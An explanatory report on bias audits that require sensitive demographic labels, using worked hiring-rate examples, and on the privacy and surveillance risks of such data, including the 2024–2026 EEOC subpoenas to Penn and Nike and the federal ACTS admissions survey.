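# Bias audits that need sensitive demographic data, and the surveillance risks they create

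## Why a bias audit needs to know people's groups, and what that risks

A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between demographic groups. Employers, lenders and courts use software to rank and screen people, and auditors test whether that software treats, say, women or Black applicants worse than others. To do this, they need a group label for each person, which is a recorded or estimated entry for the group the person belongs to. Many of these labels concern sensitive attributes such as race, religion, health or sexual orientation, and disclosing them can expose a person to harm. Someone who wanted to discriminate could use the same records that auditors usually need.

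Take a small audit. A hiring model screens 750 applicants and selects 130.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Group B | 250 | 30 | 12% |
| Everyone | 750 | 130 | 17.3% |

The disparity, the measured difference between the groups, is eight percentage points if the auditor subtracts the rates and a ratio of 0.6 if the auditor divides them. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978) set the conventional threshold for this ratio in US employment practice at four-fifths. Under these guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", the legal term for a practice that falls harder on one group. Four-fifths of 20% is 16%, or 40 people from group B, but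 the model chose 30.

Without the group labels, an auditor has only the bottom row, 130 out of 750, and cannot work out how the selections split between the groups. The total fits 87 selections from group A and 43 from group B, which is almost perfect parity. It also fits 70 from A and 60 from B, in which case group A is the one below the threshold, with a selection rate of 14% against 24%.

The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are tiny. If the employer had picked 4 of 20 from group A and 1 of 10 from group B, the ratio would be 0.5, but one more hire from B would close the gap. With the 750 applicants, by contrast, a gap of eight points or more would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in a hundred if the model gave everyone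 the same odds.

The same guidelines, issued in 1978, require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has kept none and a group is underrepresented in the job, the EEOC may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The guidelines also call for employers to adopt safeguards against improper use of these records.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and the proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither the arithmetic nor liability for disparate impact depends on the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory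 Agenda* (2026) points out that this liability is in the statute itself, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

### Errors as well as selections

Unlike a selection rate, an error-rate disparity takes into account whether the decisions were right. It is the difference between groups in how often the model rejects qualified people (false negatives) or accepts unqualified ones (false positives).

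Suppose the auditor could find out which applicants were qualified to do the job, and 30% of each group were (150 people in group A and 75 in group B). If the model selected 90 of the qualified applicants in group A and 24 of those in group B, a qualified applicant had a 60% chance of selection in group A and a 32% chance in group B. But if only 45 people in group B were qualified and the model selected 27 of them, qualified applicants had a 60% chance in both groups. The gap in overall selection rates then arose earlier, from who applied, what schooling they had, or how someone defined "qualified". The selection ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so an auditor can't identify the cause of the gap from that ratio alone.

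In the best-known audit of this kind, journalists tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They first revealed racial disparities by comparing true and false positive rates between groups (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025, *Access Denied*). Such comparisons require people's true outcomes as well as their groups, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that minimizing or anonymizing individual records to protect privacy could make the measured disparities much less reliable.

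### Why removing the attribute does not remove the bias

The obvious remedy for bias is to keep race or sex out of the model. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and many legal frameworks treat decisions made this way as non-discriminatory.

The hiring example shows why this fails. Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant lives in a certain district, and it selects 4% of the applicants who live there and 24% of everyone else. Of group B's 250 applicants, 150 live in the district and 100 live elsewhere, so the model selects 6 and 24 of them, or 30 in all. Of group A's 500, 100 live in the district and 400 live elsewhere, so it selects 4 and 96, or 100 in all. These totals match the table. The model doesn't use group membership, and it selects both groups at the same rate within the district and at the same rate outside it. The ratio of their overall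 selection rates is still 0.6 because 60% of group B's applicants live in the district, compared with 20% of group A's.

Whether that is unfair depends on whether the district is relevant to the job. But without group labels nobody can raise the question, because nothing in the model's inputs shows that the district is a stand-in for group B. In real models, the stand-in may be spread across many inputs. *Social Risks of Non-Use*, part of a 2021 white paper from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and advocacy groups, describes how a model can in effect infer group membership from zip code, income and parental status when doing so improves its predictions. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool that marked applicants down for experience with organizations such as Women Who Code.

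Deleting inputs also doesn't change what a model is built to predict. In 2020 the algorithm that assigned British school grades combined a pupil's predicted performance with the quality of the pupil's school, which put pupils from poorer or newer schools at a disadvantage. This could happen even with no sensitive attribute among the inputs.

The model being audited does not need access to the demographic labels. An auditor can store the labels separately and link them to the model's decisions only for the test. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, under certain conditions.

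### The harm of not measuring

Without demographic labels, discrimination tends to come to light by accident. Google Photos tagged pictures of Black users as gorillas, users complained in public, and Google removed the tag. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a cycle in which a company deploys a system, individuals expose an egregious error, and the company patches it. This cycle catches only errors that one person can see. A rejected applicant from group B sees only their own rejection, which looks like anybody else's, and can't see that the group's selection rate is 12%.

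Companies still often lack these labels. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who worked in or near algorithmic fairness. Their situations ranged from having no personal data to being legally required to collect group labels. Cautious legal teams advise against collecting data that the law does not require. Andrus and Villeneuve also describe a less respectable reason, which is that a company creates evidence against itself if it finds discrimination in its product and has no plan to fix it.

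Missing labels also cause institutions to overlook whole groups. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for racial data on everyone treated for symptoms. State and local authorities often omitted this information, which obscured the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people until data collection and inference improved. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, wants regulators to consider "algorithmic exclusion" as important a harm as bias, because people with little internet access and few dealings with institutions leave too little data for AI to work on. Group labels do not solve this problem, because these people have few records to label.

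The Partnership on AI also cautions that an institution that can identify a group in its data will not necessarily serve that group better. Interviews and small surveys can uncover unequal treatment with far less data. But they could not have produced the table above, and a company facing a complaint will usually want a similar one before it changes a model.

### The harm of measuring

The most obvious risk is that the data will expose sensitive facts about people. The gravest example in the Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* is deportation. A database with no field for immigration status may still hold country of birth and spoken language, from which someone can guess it. Removing names helps less than one might expect, and it helps least for members of small groups, who most need the protection. Few others share their combination of attributes, so they are the easiest to re-identify,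 or link back to a nameless record.

Misclassification causes a different kind of harm. A recruiter may perceive a person's race differently from how that person reports it on a form, and Andrus and Villeneuve note that an audit based on the form can miss discrimination based on perceived race. Estimated labels add further errors. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Its census categories combine Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, so the average can hide a disparity that affects only one community within that category. For some people, being mislabeled is itself harmful, as when software that infers gender from a face misclassifies a transgender or non-binary person.

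Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about misuse, which they define as using data for a purpose other than the one for which someone collected them or obtained consent. They doubt that the usual click-through notice amounts to consent. Another of their concerns is surveillance of whole communities. Authorities have often watched disadvantaged groups most closely in the name of improving services, and a call for more demographic data in the name of fairness can justify more surveillance. At a Partnership on AI session in June 2021, participants brought up Canada's child welfare system, where Indigenous children are the majority of those in foster care. The system collects data on identity, probably to improve outcomes, but this has led to more surveillance of Indigenous families, who have little say over how the state sees them.

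The same participants broadly agreed that the risks of using demographic data were more manageable than the risks of not using it. Their view deserves some weight because the session took place at a digital rights conference, not a hiring software industry event. But the discussion didn't measure either set of risks, and it took place years before US authorities began demanding equality records, as a later section describes.

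The Trump administration raises a different objection, that counting workers by race encourages employers to make decisions by race. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, the annual count of workers by job category, race and sex that large employers file. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency argued the requirement costs more than it is worth and may promote discrimination. The Justice Department similarly argued that the Uniform Guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. The concern is plausible, since a manager who sees a ratio of 0.6 and fears a lawsuit could hire ten more people from group B without asking what caused the gap. But this is an objection to a bad response to the ratio, and it applies less to an auditor who also examines error rates and inputs such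 as the district. Employers also lose something when the data disappear, because the data can help either side in a bias suit, as an interviewee observed in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

### What exists to misuse, and who might misuse it

How much danger a bias audit creates depends a good deal on the form in which the group data exist.

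| Form | In the hiring example | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | 750 names, each with a group | Every member of group B, at once |
| Table of probabilities | 750 names, each with an estimate, such as 0.85 for group B | A ranked list of likely members, some of them wrong |
| Inference tool | A program that turns a name and address into such an estimate | The means to label people who never applied |
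| Published aggregate | "30 of 250" | Usually nothing about any one person, unless a count is very small |

Errors in a table of probabilities do little to protect the people in it. Someone who wants to harass or detain members of group B may not mind being wrong about 15% of them, and the people wrongly listed suffer too. An employer that deletes the inference tool's labels can still use the tool to produce them again. An aggregate such as "30 of 250" is harmless, but if only one member of group B applied to a small branch office and the published count shows no selections from group B there, everyone in that office knows that person was not selected.

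Which safeguards work depends on who might misuse the data. An insider already has access. A thief has to break in, and encryption is a good defence if the key is stored elsewhere. A court or agency can order whoever holds the key to decrypt the data. The EEOC, for example, went to court for records that would identify Jewish employees of the University of Pennsylvania. A later government may inherit records that an earlier one collected in good faith, and can change the law that protected them. Participants in the 2021 session suggested that an independent nonprofit should hold the labels instead of the company under audit. That would keep the labels from the company's staff, but the nonprofit could still be subpoenaed.

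Writers on this subject cite a great many alarming cases, and the cases are not all evidence of the same thing. Repurposing means using data for an end other than the one for which they were collected, and three questions help in judging an alleged instance:

1. Did someone collect the data in order to measure discrimination?
2. Did anyone seek them, or use them, for another end?
3. Did harm follow?

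The second question covers failed attempts too, because a demand for records shows that somebody wanted them even if a judge blocked it. The third covers arrests and dismissals, but also less visible harms, such as people no longer giving information because they are afraid.

Andrus and Villeneuve's paper gives examples of data being reused or shared in troubling ways, but in the three described here, none of the data was collected for a bias audit. PATTERN was a US government tool for estimating whether prisoners would reoffend and for guiding their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was instructed to use it to choose whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The data came from criminal justice administration, and the paper documents no particular prisoner harmed by the new use. Clearview AI took what it says are more than three billion images from social media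 and used them to build a face recognition system for a new purpose, and police forces now use it. The dating app Grindr shared its users' HIV status with analytics firms, and when this became known, far fewer users disclosed it. The harm in that case is clear. These cases are good reason to distrust companies' promises about how they will use sensitive data, but an argument against bias audits in particular needs examples in which the data was collected for an audit.

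## Asking people for their demographic data

The most direct way to get group labels is to ask people for them. US employers and mortgage lenders must give every applicant the chance to state their race and sex, though nobody has to answer. Technology companies more often ask only some of their users. LinkedIn keeps a voluntary survey in its account settings, and YouTube has offered one to people who make videos. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, describes both approaches. Specialists generally prefer self-reported data because labels assigned by others are less likely to match how people see themselves.

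### From the question to the deletion

The employer with 750 applicants would first have to decide which characteristics to ask about and how finely to divide them. The usual starting point is government categories, which are coarse. A product manager in hiring software, interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, complained of having only six boxes for race and two for gender, in a scheme from the sixties. But finer categories soon leave too few people in each group. Five attributes with four options each make 1,024 combinations, more than the employer has applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. For this employer, 2% is 15 people, so the published result could omit a group of 14.

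A form can let people tick several boxes or describe themselves in their own words, but someone then has to sort the written answers into categories. LinkedIn warns users that it may file "Korean" under East Asian and "Cis Woman" under Female. Blanks are also ambiguous. At one social media company, "unknown" gender covered both people who had refused to answer and people who had never filled in the field. An audit of how strangers treat people may need labels of perceived race rather than self-reported race, and Airbnb uses perceived race.

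McCullough and Villeneuve (2025), in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, written for the Partnership on AI, say people should consent by opting in to a named use for a limited time, and should be able to change their minds. Such consent is hard to get in a job application. Applicants who suspect that leaving the question blank will count against them are not choosing freely. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, note that some scholars doubt a job seeker can ever give an employer valid consent. European and US law also limit what an employer or lender may ask, as later sections describe.

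The employer should then store the answers where recruiters can't see them. It can give each applicant a random code and keep two files, one matching codes to demographic groups and the other matching codes to hiring decisions. A small audit team can join the files and report only the selection rates. Some US lenders divide the work similarly, although their group labels are mostly estimates. Compliance staff with special access test each finished model and send it back if it discriminates. The developers never see the labels, so they can't tune a model just to pass the test, but they also learn little about why a model failed.

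Finally, the employer deletes the answers. McCullough and Villeneuve want every copy destroyed as soon as the agreed use is over. When Apple checked for bias in a feature that puts identity cards on iPhones, it asked users to opt in and kept the data for 90 days, according to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*. Deletion is the only step here that protects the answers from a later subpoena. But it also prevents a regulator or a rejected applicant from checking the audit afterwards, and an employer that is legally required to keep records may not be allowed to delete them.

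### When the wrong people answer

Suppose the employer sends its survey after making its decisions. In group A, 60% of the selected applicants and 60% of the rejected ones answer. In group B, most of the selected applicants answer, but many of the rejected ones don't because they want nothing more to do with the company.

| | Selected applicants who answer | Rejected applicants who answer | Selection rate among those who answer | True rate |
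|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 60 of 300, or 20% | 20% |
| Group B | 24 of 30 | 96 of 220 | 24 of 120, or 20% | 12% |

The audit finds perfect parity even though the true ratio is 0.6. A bigger survey with the same pattern of answers would give the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

The employer knows its decision on all 750 people, so it can see that it selected 20% of those who answered and only 14% of those who didn't (46 of 330). The people who didn't answer are clearly not a random subset. But the auditor can't tell from this comparison which group each of them belongs to, and there are so many of them that group B's true selection rate could be anywhere from 6% to 42%.

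Putting the question on the application form instead would stop the rejection from affecting who answers, but it wouldn't solve the problem. The model in the earlier example selects 4% of applicants from a certain district and 24% of everyone else. If only 25 of group B's 150 applicants from the district answer, along with 75 of its 100 from elsewhere, the model will have selected about 19 of the 100 who answered. Group B's selection rate would then look like 19%, close enough to group A's 20% that nobody would investigate.

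Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that some applicants withhold their gender when the other gender dominates the field, because they fear discrimination. Bogen reports that response rates to voluntary questions are often low, and that some communities decline or misreport more than others, probably because earlier data collection harmed them. The people an audit most needs to hear from may well be the least likely to answer.

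### What stopped companies from asking

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, presented at a conference in March 2021, reports interviews about the obstacles companies faced in collecting demographic data. Of the 38 participants, who came from 26 organizations, 34 worked for for-profit technology companies, and four in five worked in the US. The researchers found many of the participants through their own networks and LinkedIn, so the sample can't show how common each obstacle was.

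Nearly every company that collected its own data had gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, few had data on race. One product manager said that people ask "Where's race?" at every assessment. Companies worried that the public would see a request for demographic data as yet another attempt to take their data. When one social media platform asked users whether they would share more about themselves, most said no because they suspected the platform would use their answers to decide what to hide from them. A participant from finance said that so few customers answered optional surveys that the firm used the answers only to check labels it had inferred from other sources.

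Under privacy rules, companies are supposed to collect only the data they need, but a team that hasn't yet measured a disparity has trouble proving that it needs demographic data to measure one. Several requests failed for this reason. Others stalled because nobody had the authority to decide which groups mattered, or because a policy team asked why anyone was testing for a problem the company had no policy on.

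A few practitioners also admitted they weren't confident that their companies would use data collected for bias testing only for that purpose. No documented case supports this worry, but the people who raised it would have been running the tests.

More recent interviews suggest that many teams still do without demographic data. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), eleven participants reported using no fairness techniques and three reported using explicit fairness metrics. Checks were inconsistent and often relied on proxies. The participants held different roles from those in the earlier study and worked on more continents, so the two studies don't establish a trend.

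### Reporting what is missing

If the labels will always have gaps, an auditor can at least disclose the gaps. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tried to work out what that disclosure would have to include. Tomar used US census survey data in which everyone's race and sex were known, and set four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, an automated audit recommended either an ordinary model or one of four methods meant to reduce bias. Tomar then hid some or all of the labels from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed. In some runs, Tomar removed labels at random. In others, people outside the largest race-and-sex group kept their labels only a quarter as often as people in it.

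The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, which is below the baseline. With every label present, rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so this baseline reflects more than computational noise. With no labels at all, the figure was 60.2%, but much of that came from how the audit counted changes. Without labels, two of the bias-reduction methods turn into the ordinary model, and the audit counted a switch between these identical models as a change of recommendation. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

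One method sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it either widened the gap between combined race-and-sex groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-served one. It also lowered accuracy for the whole population by 13.3 percentage points. But only 1.7% of the cases where it narrowed a gap would have passed the audit's own accuracy rule. Among these, the combined groups fared worse 61.7% of the time, which is too close to the 55.0% baseline to tell apart.

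Tomar therefore proposes nine disclosures. Three describe the comparison: which methods the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, and which were effectively identical. Three help readers judge the numbers: the rerun baseline, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others. The last three concern who is worst affected: gaps between combined groups, accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is. New York's law already requires auditors to report some of this, including the number of people whose category is unknown. None of the nine requires an institution to collect more demographic data.

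The disclosures look sensible, but Tomar's conclusion that missing labels matter less than missing baselines is too reassuring for an employer running a survey. Tomar hid labels from the methods but scored the results against the true labels, which the employer doesn't have. In the hiring example, the measured disparity itself is wrong. The most useful facts the employer could publish are that 330 of 750 people gave no answer and that the model selected those people less often.

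### Letting an outside body hold the answers

In 2017 Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that trusted third parties store the sensitive data needed to discover discrimination. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* summarizes the idea. In the hiring example, applicants would send their answers to the third party under a code. The employer would send the third party the codes and hiring decisions, and get back two numbers, 20% and 12%. A recruiter could not look up an applicant's religion because the employer would not hold the answers.

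This arrangement protects well against an insider but poorly against thieves and courts. If the same body served fifty employers of this size, it would hold 37,500 labels, and a thief would need to break in only once to take them all. A court could order the body to produce the labels and the employer to produce the list matching codes to names, which together make the named list that the arrangement was meant to avoid. A small nonprofit may also be less able than a large company to pay for a long fight over a subpoena. No breach or subpoena of such a store is well known, but the idea has been tested too little for that to be very reassuring. *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was still discussing "novel approaches" to the problem as potential solutions. A later section explains how splitting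 each answer between two holders, so that neither can read it alone, would help against a thief.

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* raises a different objection, that a company can hand its responsibility to an outside body along with the data. That body then has to decide which groups matter and what to do about a disparity, without any power to change the model. One auditor interviewed for the study thought outsiders could instead make companies commit, publicly and enforceably, to using the data only to combat discrimination.

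### Who would share, and on what terms

He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in European countries how acceptable they found various arrangements for sharing data for a bias audit, and analyzed 795 of the responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, storage by a research center scored 77 and storage by a commercial company 57. Anonymizing and encrypting the data scored 76, and splitting the data between holders as well raised the score to 86. Sharing without payment scored 40, compared with 80 for sharing in return for a $5 gift card. Respondents put payment near the bottom when they ranked the features of a scheme directly, but it influenced their choices between complete schemes more than any other feature. Payment could therefore raise response rates, though a sum large enough to change a poor applicant's mind also makes the consent less free.

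Non-white respondents were somewhat more willing than white ones, at 80 against 74 when the only protection was anonymization and encryption. Bogen and McCullough and Villeneuve would lead one to expect the opposite. The result is encouraging, but these respondents already answered surveys for money, had just been through a short lesson on bias audits, and were rating hypothetical schemes, so it doesn't show how many would tell a real employer their ethnicity.

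Both guides rely on working with the communities concerned. Bogen, writing for CDT, recommends building lasting relationships with them, designing the collection and handling of data together, and agreeing on what counts as fair. She also advises avoiding, where possible, records that can easily be linked to an individual. McCullough and Villeneuve describe four degrees of participation, from consulting people by questionnaire to letting them determine how the assessment runs, and want communities to be able to contest whether a system should exist at all. They acknowledge that companies can use participation to create a false appearance of approval.

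There is little evidence that any of this gets more people to answer. Bogen cites Microsoft research in which people with disabilities were open to sharing data if doing so would help their communities, and were most comfortable when disability organizations helped collect it. Neither guide tests whether involving a community reduces the differences between people who answer and people who don't, and McCullough and Villeneuve concede that careful consent can shrink the sample. For groups too small to analyze without exposing their members, they suggest interviews or focus groups.

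## US authorities' demands for equality records, 2024 to 2026

Organizations that store equality records may receive government demands for them. Between 2024 and 2026, US authorities sought such records from the University of Pennsylvania, Nike, Harvard and more than two thousand other colleges, in each case to enforce anti-discrimination laws. They sought the kinds of records that an AI bias audit needs, though none asked for data used in such an audit. Judges had to decide how much to protect the people in those records.

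The Penn and Nike cases both began without a complaint from a worker. The EEOC normally investigates after someone complains, but any of its commissioners can also open an investigation by filing a charge. The agency can then issue a subpoena on its own authority. If the employer refuses, the EEOC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court mainly checks that the charge is valid, that the information is relevant to it, and that producing the information wouldn't unduly burden the employer. It doesn't decide whether anyone discriminated.

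### The University of Pennsylvania

In December 2023 Andrea Lucas, an EEOC commissioner who now chairs the agency, filed a charge accusing Penn of a pattern of harassment against its Jewish employees. She relied on public statements by Penn's own president and others, who had described antisemitic incidents on campus after Hamas attacked Israel that October. In July 2025 the agency issued a subpoena. The Volokh Conspiracy's *EEOC May Subpoena Penn's Records as to "Jewish-Related Organizations"* (2026), a law blog's extracts from the later court opinion, lists what it sought:

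- the names of employees who had reported antisemitic harassment to Penn
- the Jewish-related organizations on campus, with the personal phone number, email and postal address of every employee who belonged to one
- the same contact details for employees in the Jewish Studies Program
- the same for employees who had attended Penn's listening sessions on antisemitism in March 2024
- the same for employees who had received a Penn survey on antisemitism

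The University of Pennsylvania's antisemitism task force had held the listening sessions. The EEOC also asked outright for the names of employees of Jewish faith or ancestry, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*.

Penn handed over nearly 900 pages, including three complaints with the names left out. It refused to give employees' personal details without their consent, and offered instead to tell the whole workforce about the investigation and how to contact the EEOC. The agency sued on November 18, 2025.

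The EEOC wanted a list of Penn's Jewish staff, but the university does not maintain one, a spokesperson told The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Judge orders Penn to comply with federal subpoena*, 2026). The lawyers Schoepp-Wong and Kreutzer point out in *Federal Court Enforces EEOC Subpoena to UPenn in Antisemitism Probe* (2026) that US employers have to keep data on race and sex but not on religion. The list would have come from club memberships, one department's staff and the attendance records of a few meetings. It would probably have included some people who aren't Jewish, and it would have missed Jewish employees who had joined nothing. So the lack of a religion field in the personnel files gave Penn's Jewish employees little protection.

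The EEOC called this a "garden variety" request. Investigators of sexual harassment or racial discrimination also ask employers how to reach possible victims and witnesses. People in Jewish groups were more likely than others to have seen antisemitism, and there were far fewer of them to ask about than in the whole workforce. The agency wanted personal contact details so it could speak to employees without Penn monitoring the conversation. It argued that it could not find out whether Penn had responded adequately to harassment without the names.

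Penn replied that the subpoena invaded its employees' private affairs and burdened their freedom of association, and that a less intrusive method was available. Several organizations joined the case on Penn's side, including the American Academy of Jewish Research, a Jewish law students' association and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). They warned that the government would create a central registry of the university's Jews, and both they and Penn invoked Nazi Germany. The organizations also feared that a leak could lead to violence, that the EEOC might share the data with other parts of the government, and that employees would withdraw from Jewish groups. Hundreds of people at Penn had already signed a petition against the EEOC's actions.

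During the case, the agency stopped asking which organization each person belonged to, a change the AAUP credits to its own intervention. This mattered because membership in a particular group might reveal whether someone was a Zionist or an anti-Zionist.

Judge Gerald Pappert ruled for the EEOC on March 31, 2026. He gave Penn until May 1 to comply but said it need not reveal anyone's affiliation with a specific Jewish organization. He thought the request for lists was "ineptly worded" but had an understandable purpose, and he called the comparisons with the Nazis "unfortunate and inappropriate". He then took the objections in turn:

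| Objection | Pappert's answer |
|---|---|
| The details are private | Addresses and phone numbers are not intimate facts like a diagnosis or a person's debts. Penn had not shown that its employees kept their Jewish affiliations confidential, and the Jewish Studies Program puts its staff's names and pictures on its website. |
| Disclosure would endanger people | The law requires evidence of a substantial risk of serious bodily harm. In the precedent he cited, a city had disclosed the addresses of undercover officers to a violent gang. General statements about antisemitism in the country fell well short of that. |
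| The data could leak | Title VII forbids EEOC staff to make public what they gather before a proceeding begins. A breach is always possible, but that alone is no reason to stop the government collecting information. |
| Other agencies could get the data | The objectors cited a 2025 executive order on access to agency records, but nothing indicated that it required the EEOC to share investigation files. |
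| People would leave Jewish groups | The government's interest in investigating discrimination justified the burden, which was smaller now that Penn did not have to name anyone's organization. |
| The EEOC could use a notice or a hotline | A notice would pass through the employer under investigation, which could confuse or frighten people. Either method would leave it to victims to come forward, when the point of a commissioner's charge is that they don't have to. |

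The last answer is hard to dispute, because an employer accused of tolerating harassment is poorly placed to pass on messages for the agency investigating it. The first is less convincing. A phone number alone reveals nothing about religion, but its inclusion on a list of people with ties to Jewish life reveals something about its owner's religion, even if the list doesn't name the organization. Asking for every employee's contact details would have affected many more people but disclosed nobody's religion.

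Pappert also did not fully answer the objectors' fear that nothing would prevent the EEOC from passing the data to another agency. He found nothing that required the EEOC to share it, and the Title VII rule he quoted forbids making information public, which is different from sending it to another office of the same government.

On April 27 Pappert paused his order while Penn appealed. According to the extracts in *Judge Reaffirms* (Volokh, 2026), he still thought Penn had little chance of winning, but accepted that it had narrowly shown irreparable harm and that a delay would not greatly hurt the EEOC. Penn argued that no court had ever enforced a subpoena making an employer identify employees of a particular religion. Pappert answered that the subpoena's purpose was not unusual, even if the investigation might be.

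The EEOC dropped the subpoena on July 23, and Penn agreed to end its appeal. Penn said that none of the personal contact information had been disclosed, and the EEOC remained free to continue its wider investigation (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). The AAUP continued to challenge the order, and the appeals court vacated it in October (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*). The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Federal appeals court tosses old ruling in EEOC lawsuit against Penn* (2026) describes this as the end of a precedent for seeking people's contact information on the basis of religion. The order never bound courts in other cases, though Schoepp-Wong and Kreutzer had expected it to persuade them. Vacating it does not make similar subpoenas unlawful.

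### Nike

In May 2024 Lucas filed a charge alleging that Nike had discriminated against white employees. She based it on Nike's public statements, according to *Civil rights agency moves to drop subpoena action against Nike*, an Associated Press report (Olson, 2026). Nike had described its mentoring programs, published figures showing increased minority representation in its leadership, and announced a goal of 35% racial and ethnic minorities in its corporate workforce by 2025. The figures were aggregates, much like the counts in an EEO-1 report, and nobody could have used them to identify a particular worker.

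The EEOC then subpoenaed records that dealt much more directly with individual workers. It sought years of data on employment decisions, including how Nike chose people for layoffs and how it tracked and used information on workers' race and ethnicity. It also sought details of mentoring, leadership and career programs that it suspected of excluding people by race. Early in 2026 the agency asked a federal court in Missouri to make Nike comply in full.

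Nike called this "a surprising and unusual escalation" and said it had already provided thousands of pages and was preparing more. In court, it described the subpoena as a fishing expedition, arguing that the EEOC wanted information about every employment decision in the hope of finding something wrong with one.

On August 12 the EEOC moved to drop the court action because Nike had provided information between March and August, which left nothing in dispute. It is unclear whether Nike gave the agency everything it wanted, or how much of the material identifies individual workers, because the EEOC would not go into detail and Nike declined to comment. The dispute ended without a ruling on whether the subpoena was too broad. In a similar case, a judge ordered the insurer Northwestern Mutual to comply with an EEOC subpoena for its diversity records (Michelle, 2026, *Judge Orders Northwestern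 Mutual To Hand Over DEI Records In EEOC Probe*).

The hiring example shows how published totals can lead to such a demand. Suppose the employer publishes its selection rates, 20% for group A and 12% for group B. It then drops the district from its model, and the next year it selects 40 of 250 applicants from group B instead of 30, raising that group's rate to 16%. An agency worried about group B could investigate the first year's figures, and one worried about group A could investigate the second year's, especially if the employer had announced a target. Either agency would then ask for individual applicants' records, because the totals can't show whether the rate changed because the employer removed a bad input or because it started preferring group B.

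The EEOC's reason for seeking individual records is the same as an auditor's, and it counts in the agency's favor. Title VII protects white workers too, and if a company closed a mentoring program to them, the agency could hardly establish that from a diversity report. Nike's objection to the breadth of the subpoena is also reasonable, because an investigation of particular programs does not obviously need years of records about decisions affecting everyone else.

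A company following the case might well decide to publish less, or to stop recording race where the law allows. Without those records, it would have less to hand over but could not run a bias audit. The EEOC has proposed ending the EEO-1 report, which would give the agency fewer routine totals and perhaps make it rely more on subpoenas.

### College admissions

The Supreme Court barred affirmative action in college admissions in 2023. On August 7, 2025, President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect data that would show whether colleges still considered race, and gave it 120 days. The department's statistics agency responded with the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Judge F. Dennis Saylor, 2026) describes how the survey came about and what it requires.

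The agency had collected admissions data by race for years, but never in this detail. Through ACTS, it asks for counts of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex, broken down by test scores, grades, family income and parents' education. ACTS also covers graduate students, by field of study, and in the first year the agency also asked for data from the previous six years. The department announced that it might use the results for "risk-based enforcement", meaning that it would choose whom to investigate based on the figures.

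These are aggregates, but many of the counts will be tiny. Suppose a form has 80 boxes, one for each combination of eight racial categories, two sexes and five test-score bands. If a doctoral program has 40 applicants, at least half the boxes are empty, and many of the others will contain one person. If only one Native American woman applied, anyone who knows she applied can find her score band, and the matching table of admitted students shows whether she got in.

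Members of the public raised this danger of re-identification in comments to the agency, which received more than 3,400 comments in the first round. Saylor found the agency's answers to the various concerns largely cursory. The government later outlined some privacy measures in court. The method of transfer created a further risk. A college could run a program on its own computers to produce the counts, or it could send student-level records to a third party through an "Aggregator Tool". Several colleges got a virus warning when they tried to download the tool.

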